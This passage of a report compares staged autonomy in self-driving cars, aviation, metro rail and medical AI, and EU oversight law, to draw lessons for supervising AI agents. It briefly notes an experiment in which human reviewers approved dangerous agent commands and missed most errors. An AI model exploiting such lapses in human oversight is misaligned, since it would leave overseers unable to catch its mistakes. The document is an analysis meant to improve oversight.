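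The difficult part is the handover to the driver. International rules for these systems give the driver about ten seconds to respond before the car must begin to stop. In that time a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h or 264 metres at 95 km/h, and it has to handle whatever triggered the request without the driver's help. A maker that can build such a car has done much of the work for level 4, but can sell it only as a car that lets the driver do other things, such as read email, in a traffic jam.

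### Where the two companies stood in late 2026

Tesla's driverless miles grew quickly in 2026, from a very low base. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the total by July, and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported a million by early September. In one week in October, Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin, more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 there in the spring. Musk declared that the race with Waymo had never been "a real contest". *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compared the companies nationally.

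| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles in total | 271.3 million by the end of June | Nearly 2 million by October |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.90 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week, to mid-October) |
| Where it operates | 14 cities in September | Six metropolitan areas, one of them with safety drivers |

The number of Waymo cities comes from *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In the spring, Waymo gave about 500,000 paid rides a week across the United States. In September it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier. According to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), the company expanded its service in five areas in late October, adding a total area roughly the size of Tesla's whole Houston zone.

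There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance in the same areas, while its cars had three. Crashes with any injury were down by 82%. The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88, which makes sense because a careful car can still be hit from behind.

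IIHS found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81% per mile, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally call the police, the reduction was 68% overall, but it ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for mileage data, because companies don't have to report it.

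Even a clean record over Tesla's first 380,000 miles would be only slight evidence that its cars are safer than people. Its head of AI said in July that those miles had produced "zero notable incidents", but it is unclear which incidents count as notable. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 29% chance of having none.

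Tangermann cites a worrying estimate, based on federal crash reports, that Tesla's taxis crashed three times as often as human drivers even while monitors were still aboard. But companies have to report scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention. IIHS reviewed 736 reported crashes of self-driving cars and judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Tesla's ratio could shrink a lot if it counted only the crashes a human driver would probably have reported.

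### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a trained operator aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

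Uber relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. While its software was driving, it switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid erratic stops, and nothing in the car was designed to alert her. A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB blamed the operator's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

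So paying supervisors isn't enough, and having one can lead engineers to leave out other protections. In the shop, a developer who knows that an employee approves every payment the refund agent makes might see no need for a hard limit in the payment software. Without that limit, the software wouldn't block a $40,000 refund that the employee approved without reading.

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had already removed its safety drivers in San Francisco when, on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. A driverless car is supposed to pull over when something goes wrong, and in most collisions that would have been right. A person in the driver's seat would probably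 have known that someone was under the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company hadn't been open about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business and moved the technical work to its driver-assistance systems. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether Cruise's crash rate was good or bad. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it didn't have the mileage to calculate a rate.

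### The people who remain

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can send a question to a remote employee, who views its camera feeds and may choose a lane or suggest a path. The car's software still controls the steering and brakes and can reject the advice. Under the definitions used for agents, the car is fully autonomous most of the time but has a human in the loop whenever it waits for an answer.

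Waymo told the US Senate that about 70 of these employees are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of them work in the Philippines. Cruise told CNBC in 2023 that it had one for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars asked for help every four or five miles, though the cars resolved many of these requests before anyone answered.

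Figures on how often remote staff assist self-driving cars came out because Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies for them in February 2026. All seven refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but California's regulator has since published data that give part of the answer. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in the state made 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September, about four for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles. A small staff can handle that many stops, about 73 an hour, if they are spread out.

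Requests for human help can come in bursts. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at the same time. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked streets. A company that plans its staffing around the average number of requests can run short when one event affects many cars at once.

Markey's investigation also found a case in which the human made the mistake. All the companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote employee gave it wrong information. The car therefore didn't reliably reject bad advice, though one case doesn't show how common such cases are, and Markey is a critic of the industry.

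Tesla told Markey in March that its remote staff can go beyond advising a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. At a Senate hearing in February, a Tesla executive had answered a question about hacking by saying that nobody could reach the driving controls from outside the vehicle. Delay matters much more for remote driving than for giving advice. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla didn't disclose its lag, while Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas.

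The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate, and Markey is writing a bill that would set standards for the location, qualifications and connection speed of remote staff. If it passes, the law will require a certain kind of human help for cars advertised as needing no human driver.

### Was customers' supervision a necessary stage?

Waymo removed the driver without ever selling a supervised car, so supervision by customers isn't a necessary step. Supervision by trained staff may be, because both companies used it before they let cars drive alone. Tesla had millions of cars on the road, and its customers had driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving. But when it started a taxi service, it still put its own employees in the cars, kept to small areas and expanded them gradually, much as Waymo had done.

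It is less clear whether Tesla's customers brought driverless cars closer. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with operators, by early 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public. If miles mattered most, Tesla should have opened one first. But the companies' technology also differs. Waymo's cars use lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and one large neural network that turns images into steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, a Waymo vice president argues that such a network can't meet the company's safety standard on its own. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Tesla's rapid growth in 2026 may yet prove him wrong. Comparing only two companies can't show how much of the difference in their progress comes from the supervisors.

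Funding is a better argument for Tesla's route. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could pay for more than a decade of testing before its taxis earned much. General Motors gave up on Cruise and kept its driver-assistance business, which already had paying customers. A company without a rich parent may have to sell a supervised product or stop development. Revenue from supervised driving can therefore speed up autonomy, even if the data from customers turn out to be worth little.

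But the same income gives a company less reason to remove the driver. Mercedes moved from level 3 back to level 2 because the supervised system was cheaper and worked on more roads. Tesla told buyers that supervision would soon end, but its drivers have been supervising the system for ten years. The history of self-driving cars therefore only partly supports the stepping-stone view. Waymo succeeded in removing the driver in stages, with professionals supervising, but wherever companies have sold systems that customers must supervise, that supervision has so far continued.

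### What carries over to software agents

Of the lessons from self-driving cars, the one about human inattention applies best to AI agents. Google's employees, Tesla's customers and the programmers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment all supervised a machine that was usually right. The case of Uber's operator suggests that making supervision someone's job helps less than one might hope.

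The handover is much easier for most agents than for cars. A refund agent, for example, can hold a payment until someone has time to look at it. The level 3 arrangement that carmakers struggled to sell is therefore quite practical in an office, provided the agent stops before the harmful step. Agents that trade shares or defend computer networks are closer to cars, because waiting can itself do harm.

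Supervised agents are also more useful than supervised cars. Watching a car drive takes as long as driving it, but a programmer who reads a plan, leaves the agent to work and checks the result may save most of a day. Taxi companies have a strong reason to remove the driver, whose wages are a large part of the cost of a ride. Companies that use agents can get much of the benefit while keeping someone to check the work, so supervision of agents could last longer even if they become as reliable as Waymo's cars.

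Waymo's method depends on boundaries that many agents don't have. Waymo knows which streets its cars will use, and it can put a specialist back in the driver's seat when it enters a new city. A refund agent with a $100 limit has a similar boundary. A general-purpose agent with a web browser may encounter a new situation every few minutes, and its developer often releases it to everyone on the same day.

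Self-driving cars are also easier to judge than agents that handle refunds. Crashes leave damage, the law requires companies to report them, and police records show roughly how often human drivers have them. Even so, IIHS had to discard hundreds of duplicate reports and decide case by case which crashes counted. Few shops know how often their employees pay the wrong refund, so they couldn't tell whether an agent was 82% better. An owner who wants to follow Waymo's example could start by measuring how often employees make mistakes.

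Remote assistance may be the part of self-driving that AI agents can copy most directly. One employee could answer questions for dozens of refund agents, each of which works alone until it gets stuck. The agents would have to recognise when they are stuck and ask at different times. If a manufacturer recalled a popular kettle, every agent might ask about it on the same morning, and the shop would need either more people or agents that could safely leave customers waiting.

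## Staged permission in aviation, rail and medicine

Regulators in aviation, rail and medicine were widening permissions in stages long before the first driverless taxi. Some of these stages ended when the person was no longer needed. Others have lasted for decades, with a person staying beside a machine that does most of the work, and some of these would have continued even with more evidence about the machine.

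### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

The best example of staged permission with numbers comes from twin-engine airliners, though it did not involve removing a person. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine can fly on the other, but it has to reach an airport before that one fails too. American rules therefore kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. J. Lynn Helms, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the early 1980s, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let them fly long routes over water, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader. In February 1985, TWA flew a twin-engine Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under a 120-minute limit. The 767 burned 7,000 lb less fuel per hour than a three-engine airliner on the same route.

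Airlines call this permission ETOPS, short for extended operations. It began in 1977 with a 75-minute limit for the Caribbean (FAA, 2007). The table shows the later steps alongside the engine-shutdown rates in FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the standard for approving aircraft based on their service record.

| Permitted time from an airport | Introduced | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline needs first |
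|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 or fewer | A year with the same aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 or fewer | A year at 120 minutes |
| More than 180 minutes | 2000 for some North Pacific flights, 2007 more widely | 0.01 or fewer | Approval for 180 minutes |

A manufacturer can normally use this method only after the aircraft and engine have run for 250,000 engine-hours in service worldwide. The threshold for 180 minutes allows five shutdowns over that many hours.

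Data on so few events can be enough because the FAA counts single-engine shutdowns, which are fairly common and mostly harmless, instead of double failures. Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, and the two fail independently. An eight-hour flight has 16 engine-hours, so the chance that one engine shuts down is 16 × 0.00002, or 0.00032. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying these gives about one double failure in 52 million flights. By the rule of three, an airline that counted only double failures would need about 156 million flights without one to show that the rate was this low.

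Engineers can also learn as much about an engine from a shutdown near an airport as from one in mid-ocean, and the one near an airport endangers far fewer people. The FAA counts shutdowns across the whole world fleet, including aircraft that never leave the 60-minute zone. Manufacturers could therefore collect the evidence for each step before they had permission to take it.

The calculation fails if both engines stop for the same reason. The FAA describes two airliners that landed with no engine power, one in 1983 after the ground crew loaded too little fuel and one in 2001 after a fuel leak. ETOPS rules therefore require a low-fuel alert and restrict maintenance that could introduce the same fault into both engines.

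Even after an aircraft is approved, each airline has to show that it can maintain and operate it. By that standard, a shop that bought a proven AI refund agent would still need a record of running it properly.

After granting permission, the FAA continues to track an airline's average shutdown rate over the previous 12 months, but it doesn't withdraw approval just because the rate is high. An airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay under the 0.01 limit, while an airline with ten such aircraft would exceed it after one. The FAA therefore looks at causes first. If the shutdowns come from a common problem in how the airline runs its ETOPS flights, the FAA can shorten the permitted time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

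A long service record isn't essential either. The FAA created a route for the Boeing 777 to be approved before it carried a passenger. The manufacturer must show that the design avoids the flaws of its earlier aircraft and put the new aircraft through demanding ground and flight tests. This route depends on engineers understanding the faults of earlier aircraft, which gives an aircraft manufacturer an advantage over the developer of a new kind of AI agent.

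Staging may also have sped up the improvement in engine reliability that regulators were measuring. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours the best the industry could achieve. The rate later fell to 0.01 or lower, and the FAA gives much of the credit to ETOPS requirements for design and maintenance. Engines might have improved anyway, but manufacturers had a published target, and meeting it would earn a valuable permission. Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

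### Two pilots in an aircraft that can land itself

In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident carrying passengers touched down automatically at Heathrow. Regulators then let airlines land automatically in thicker fog as the equipment proved reliable. Many airliners can now land themselves when the pilots can barely see the runway. But pilots still set up and watch each automatic landing, and abandon it if something goes wrong. They usually land by hand. More recently, an Airbus A350 taxied, took off and landed by itself. A photograph caption in FLYER describes its two pilots' hands "hovering over the controls".

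In the 1950s, a long airline flight might have carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as the pilots. Airlines dropped each of these positions after equipment and the pilots had taken over all of its work. Going from two pilots to one is harder because part of each pilot's job is to check the other.

Manufacturers have proposed a partial separation, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project included two simulator experiments, with rest periods of up to 150 minutes. It found several things that a second pilot does and that no available system does as well:

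- **Noticing that a pilot is ill.** In a simulation study, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Sensors are less reliable, especially when a pilot is confused but still conscious.
- **Catching mistakes.** In one scenario, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The error lasted until the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together.
- **Being available at once.** People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiment told woken pilots to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this hard to follow.
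- **Covering for breaks.** Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little less than once every two hours on average, and a pilot flying alone can't leave the seat.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated". They couldn't assess some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot because manufacturers had given them no details. They didn't show that flying with one pilot is dangerous, but the proposal's supporters have to prove that it is as safe as flying with two, and the second pilot stays until they do.

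The result surprised few people, because EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change before crews could shrink (AIN, 2025). That month it also moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot. This is a sensible way to test an alarm that detects illness, since the second pilot can confirm whether it was right. It is a weaker test of how a lone pilot would cope, because both pilots will still be in the cockpit.

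EASA is also preparing for machines that need less human help. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency's first proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, the agency extended its technical guidance to advanced automation, including operations where the human is elsewhere or absent. The guidance prepares for later rules but doesn't allow airlines to fly with one pilot.

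Unions are campaigning against any reduction in crew size. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, calls for at least two pilots throughout every flight and describes smaller crews as cost-cutting. Pilots have jobs to protect, but the financial case for removing them is also weaker than it looks. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new automation and training, and saw no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, whereas TWA could count the fuel it saved on every flight.

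### A permission that the FAA took back

For more than 40 years, until September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted exemptions that let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. When the FAA granted the first exemption in 1984, it had no data showing that safety would suffer, and it hoped the flights would provide data on safety.

FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that, over 18 years, these jets had about twice the accident rate of Citations that the FAA had certified under its rules for smaller aircraft, with one pilot flying in both cases. The rate is per aircraft, so it doesn't account for how much each one flew. The comparison also covers only single-pilot flights, so it doesn't measure how much a second pilot would have helped. Bryan Bedford, who runs the FAA, described the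 evidence differently in October. According to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026), he said that single-pilot flights under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights.

The FAA's evidence about supervision is clearer. The exemptions required particular training and checks, but when the FAA began a detailed review in 2024, it found incomplete and falsified records. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. These companies had no continuing contact with the pilots they had trained, so a pilot might not know the exemption had ended. Under ETOPS, by contrast, manufacturers and airlines recalculate the shutdown rate every month. Bedford has said he is open to discussing a new route to single-pilot flight, but the aircraft's owners would have to start again under stricter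 conditions.

### Two metro lines

Rail engineers grade automation by the work that remains for staff.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A driver controls the train, with equipment that enforces signals or speed limits |
| 2 | The train drives between stations; a driver closes the doors, starts it and deals with faults |
| 3 | Nobody drives from a cab, but an attendant aboard looks after the doors and can take over in an emergency |
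| 4 | The train runs with no staff aboard, while people in a control room manage the line |

London's Victoria line has run at grade 2 since it opened in 1968. London Transport had tested the system on a short branch of the Central line from 1964. The driver closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train accelerates, obeys the signals and stops at the next platform. In the terms used for AI agents, the driver is in the loop at each departure and on the loop until the next station. The line has since had new trains and signalling, but its trains still have drivers.

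Line 1 of the Paris Metro opened in 1900, and people drove its trains for more than a century. Its operator, RATP, had run Line 14 without drivers since 1998, so it had evidence from its own network. To convert Line 1, RATP installed platform doors, replaced the signalling and bought trains without cabs. The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011, sharing the track with trains that still had drivers. RATP then gradually replaced the old trains, and the whole line was at grade 4 by the end of 2012.

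The Victoria line had a 43-year head start, so a lack of evidence about automatic driving can't explain why its drivers stayed. Several other explanations are possible.

The Victoria line still has drivers partly because it has no platform doors. Drivers watch for people on the track, and doors remove most of that job by keeping people off it. Doors make it easier to run trains without drivers, but they are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. London's Jubilee line has had them at its newer underground stations since 1999 and still has drivers, while Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since 1985, relying on sensors that detect people on the track.

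Regulation explains less, because British authorities had accepted trains without a driver in a cab long before Paris converted Line 1. London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987 at grade 3. Converting the Victoria line would still require its own safety case, and evacuation would be a difficult part of it. London's deep tunnels are barely wider than the trains, so passengers have to leave through the ends. Line 1 mostly runs just below the street, with both tracks in one wider tunnel.

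The driver's remaining tasks are expensive to automate. RATP spent several hundred million euros on Line 1, and Transport for London has estimated that converting its network would cost billions of pounds. The extra benefit to London would also be modest, because supervised automation has already delivered most of what it wanted. With drivers aboard, the Victoria line already runs a train every 100 seconds at its busiest, because the machine does the part of the job that determines how closely trains can follow each other.

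Labour relations also differed between Paris and London. RATP negotiated for years before the change and moved Line 1's drivers to other work instead of dismissing them. In London, the British government made work on driverless trains a condition of emergency funding during the pandemic, and the unions opposed it. Driverless trains also give management more bargaining power. During the French strikes of December 2019, Lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the Metro stopped. Operators therefore have a reason to remove drivers, and unions have a reason to resist, regardless of the safety record.

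It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, because the two cities differ in all of them except regulation. Cost and timing probably mattered most. An operator can remove the driver most cheaply when it is replacing its trains and signalling anyway, and RATP did it then. London replaced the Victoria line's trains between 2009 and 2011 with new ones that had cabs, which committed it to drivers for decades more.

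### An eye test without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks eye photographs for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image, and it could do so from its first day on the American market.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, led the trial. Staff at ten primary care clinics, most with no experience of eye photography, photographed 900 people with diabetes after a few hours of training. The system either recommended that each person see an eye specialist or advised another test in 12 months. An independent centre judged the same eyes using more detailed images, and the investigators could compare the results for 819 people.

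| Measure | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the disease whom it detected | More than 85% | 87.2% |
| Share of people without it whom it cleared | More than 82.5% | 90.7% |

The system therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease. That error rate is more tolerable here than it would be for an agent that sends payments, where it would be unacceptable, because the disease usually develops slowly and the patient should have another test in a year. Many people with diabetes also don't see an eye specialist regularly, and in a clinic with nobody qualified to read the photographs, the alternative is often no examination.

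A trial of 819 people could answer the FDA's questions about unsupervised use because those questions concerned common errors. About a quarter of the participants had the disease, so there were plenty of cases to detect. The trial also tested the system alone, without a doctor whose corrections could hide its mistakes, and the developer had locked the software beforehand.

If the system finds disease, an eye specialist still examines the patient and decides on treatment, so false alarms reach a doctor. Only patients it clears go home without that examination. The FDA also limited IDx-DR to adults not already diagnosed with this eye disease, and advised against using it on pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly.

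### A breast scan with a radiologist

AI has greatly changed breast screening, but radiologists still read the scans. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

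The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with only a small difference in false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings are often ones that the screening missed. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

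The second radiologist no longer reads most scans, but the first still reads every one. MASAI tested AI and radiologists together, so its results, like a record of supervised refunds, can't justify removing the last radiologist.

Researchers could test the software by itself, but they would need a large trial because cancer is much rarer in screening than eye disease was in the IDx-DR trial. That trial included about 200 people with the disease, and at six cancers per 1,000 women, a screening trial would need about 33,000 women to include as many. MASAI was large enough, so size alone doesn't explain why radiologists stayed. Sweden already had radiologists reading every scan, and its most urgent problem was having too few to read each one twice. Cutting the readings by almost half solved much of that problem without letting the software clear women on its own.

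This could last a long time, but it may become less safe. A radiologist who learns that low-scoring scans are almost always harmless might read them less carefully. Radiologists could also lose skill, as some researchers suspect Polish colonoscopy doctors have. A health service would then be paying for a reading that adds less every year.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah aims to allow unsupervised use of a medical AI agent after a period of supervised use. In January 2026, it let Doctronic use an agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. It passes a request to a doctor if it is unclear whether the renewal is appropriate.

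Healthesystems describes three phases:

1. A doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy.
2. Doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. The agent continues until the contract ends, with monthly reviews.

Fortune (2026) gives a stricter first threshold of 250 renewals in each category of medication, followed by checks on 10% of cases. An agent could complete 250 renewals of blood-pressure drugs without showing how well it handles antidepressants, so a separate threshold for each category would provide much better evidence.

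According to state data reported by TechTarget, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. If the agent performed the same way in the second phase, it would renew prescriptions for about 720 of the 1,000 patients, and doctors would later disagree with about 65 of those renewals. Some of these disagreements might be minor. For example, a doctor might have preferred a blood test first. But in the second phase, the patient may already have the drug when the doctor objects.

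The 9% disagreement suggests that the doctors weren't approving everything automatically, but they work for Doctronic and the sample was small. Fierce Healthcare reports that Utah has begun an independent review. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase came to no harm, the agent could still seriously harm as many as one in 83, by the rule of three. Healthesystems also describes the phases as depending on how many patients the agent has handled, not on how well it did. A count is simple to enforce, but by itself it would let a poor agent advance as fast as a good one.

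Progress has been slower than the company expected. Its founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in the first year, but the pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described the results released in May. One founder said, "The AI is still doing all the work", although a doctor was checking each renewal.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and some of the clinicians responsible for licensing said the program had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). ACDIS reports that the state responded that doctors were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. This response addresses concerns about the present but not about the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board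 to seek strong safeguards and preserve oversight by doctors.

Utah has continued to expand the experiment. In October it announced pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These evaluators should provide better evidence than a company's own doctors. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

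### Why some people left and others stayed

Organisations removed people from a job when they had found another way to do everything those people did, including tasks that weren't in their job title. Better automation of the main task isn't enough if the organisation still needs the person for something else. On the driverless Line 1, platform doors keep people off the track, and control-room and station staff deal with faults. The Victoria line automated the driving in 1968, but the driver still handled the doors, the track and emergencies. Automatic landing took over one of a pilot's tasks, but pilots still had to check each other's decisions.

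Permission also came more easily when the machine could stop safely. A driverless train can usually brake and wait, and IDx-DR can refer a patient to a specialist. An airliner over the Atlantic may have to keep flying for three hours or more, whatever has happened to its pilot. Refund agents are more like trains, since a payment can wait until morning.

Operators and regulators allowed the last stage, in which the machine works alone, only when they had evidence of it working without a person. RATP had that evidence from its driverless Line 14, and the FDA had it from a trial without doctors. EASA, by contrast, has evidence only from flights with two pilots, and the MASAI trial covers only scans that radiologists read.

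Finally, the benefit had to justify the effort. In eye care, removing the person let clinics without a specialist offer a test they otherwise couldn't. In London and in Swedish breast screening, supervised automation had already provided much of the benefit, so removing the last person would have added less and still meant a new safety case, new equipment or a dispute with a union. Supervised stages like these can become permanent without anyone deciding to keep them.

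Utah's pilot meets several of these conditions. The task is narrow, the agent can refer a case to a doctor, and patients who struggle to get an appointment have a lot to gain. The second phase would also produce the first decisions that take effect without a doctor's prior approval. But a doctor who renews an antidepressant may also ask how the patient is sleeping and notice that the drug has stopped working. If Utah wants to remove the doctor from renewals, someone or something else has to make those checks.

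## Laws and liability rules that keep a person responsible

An organisation may have a person oversee a machine because somebody has to be responsible for the result. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles for a person in an automated process, and correcting errors is only one of them. A person may also give reasons for a decision, treat the people it affects with respect, slow the process down or take the legal blame. If the refund agent became more accurate than the shop's employee, it would no longer need her corrections. But a customer whose claim it rejected might still want a person to hear his complaint, and his lawyer would want to know who was responsible.

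### The EU's oversight requirement

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in regulated products. An agent that issues refunds isn't classed as high-risk, but one that decides which customers may pay in instalments probably is.

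The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
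- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

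Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. An employee on the loop, who watches the instalment agent and can stop it, may be enough to satisfy it. Article 26 also requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could arguably comply even if its overseers miss most of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

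These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an EU regulation postponing them came into force on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

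Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This wording allows lighter oversight but provides no way for a system to become exempt from it. A developer whose instalment agent rarely made mistakes could argue for occasional checks instead of constant monitoring. But if the developer also made the agent more autonomous, the same wording could justify closer oversight.

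The requirement could still end for a whole category of systems. Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission take a use off the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and its removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. One developer's good record wouldn't be enough. A developer can also avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its system doesn't materially influence decisions, but an agent that decides alone can't use that exemption.

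### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone's online loan application counts, but refusing a $40 refund almost certainly doesn't.

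A company may leave such a decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 allows full autonomy in some cases, as long as people are available to hear appeals. If an agent turns down 10,000 applications and 2% of the applicants object, staff have to review 200 cases instead of 10,000. These cases are easier to check than a queue of mostly correct decisions, because each comes with the applicant's explanation of what the agent got wrong. But an applicant who doesn't know that the agent made a mistake may never object.

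A company can't avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign everything. According to the World Economic Forum article on oversight, regulators expect the reviewer to be able to overturn the decision and to know enough to assess the whole case. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Having a bank employee make the final decision is therefore not enough by itself to avoid Article 22 if she nearly always follows the score.

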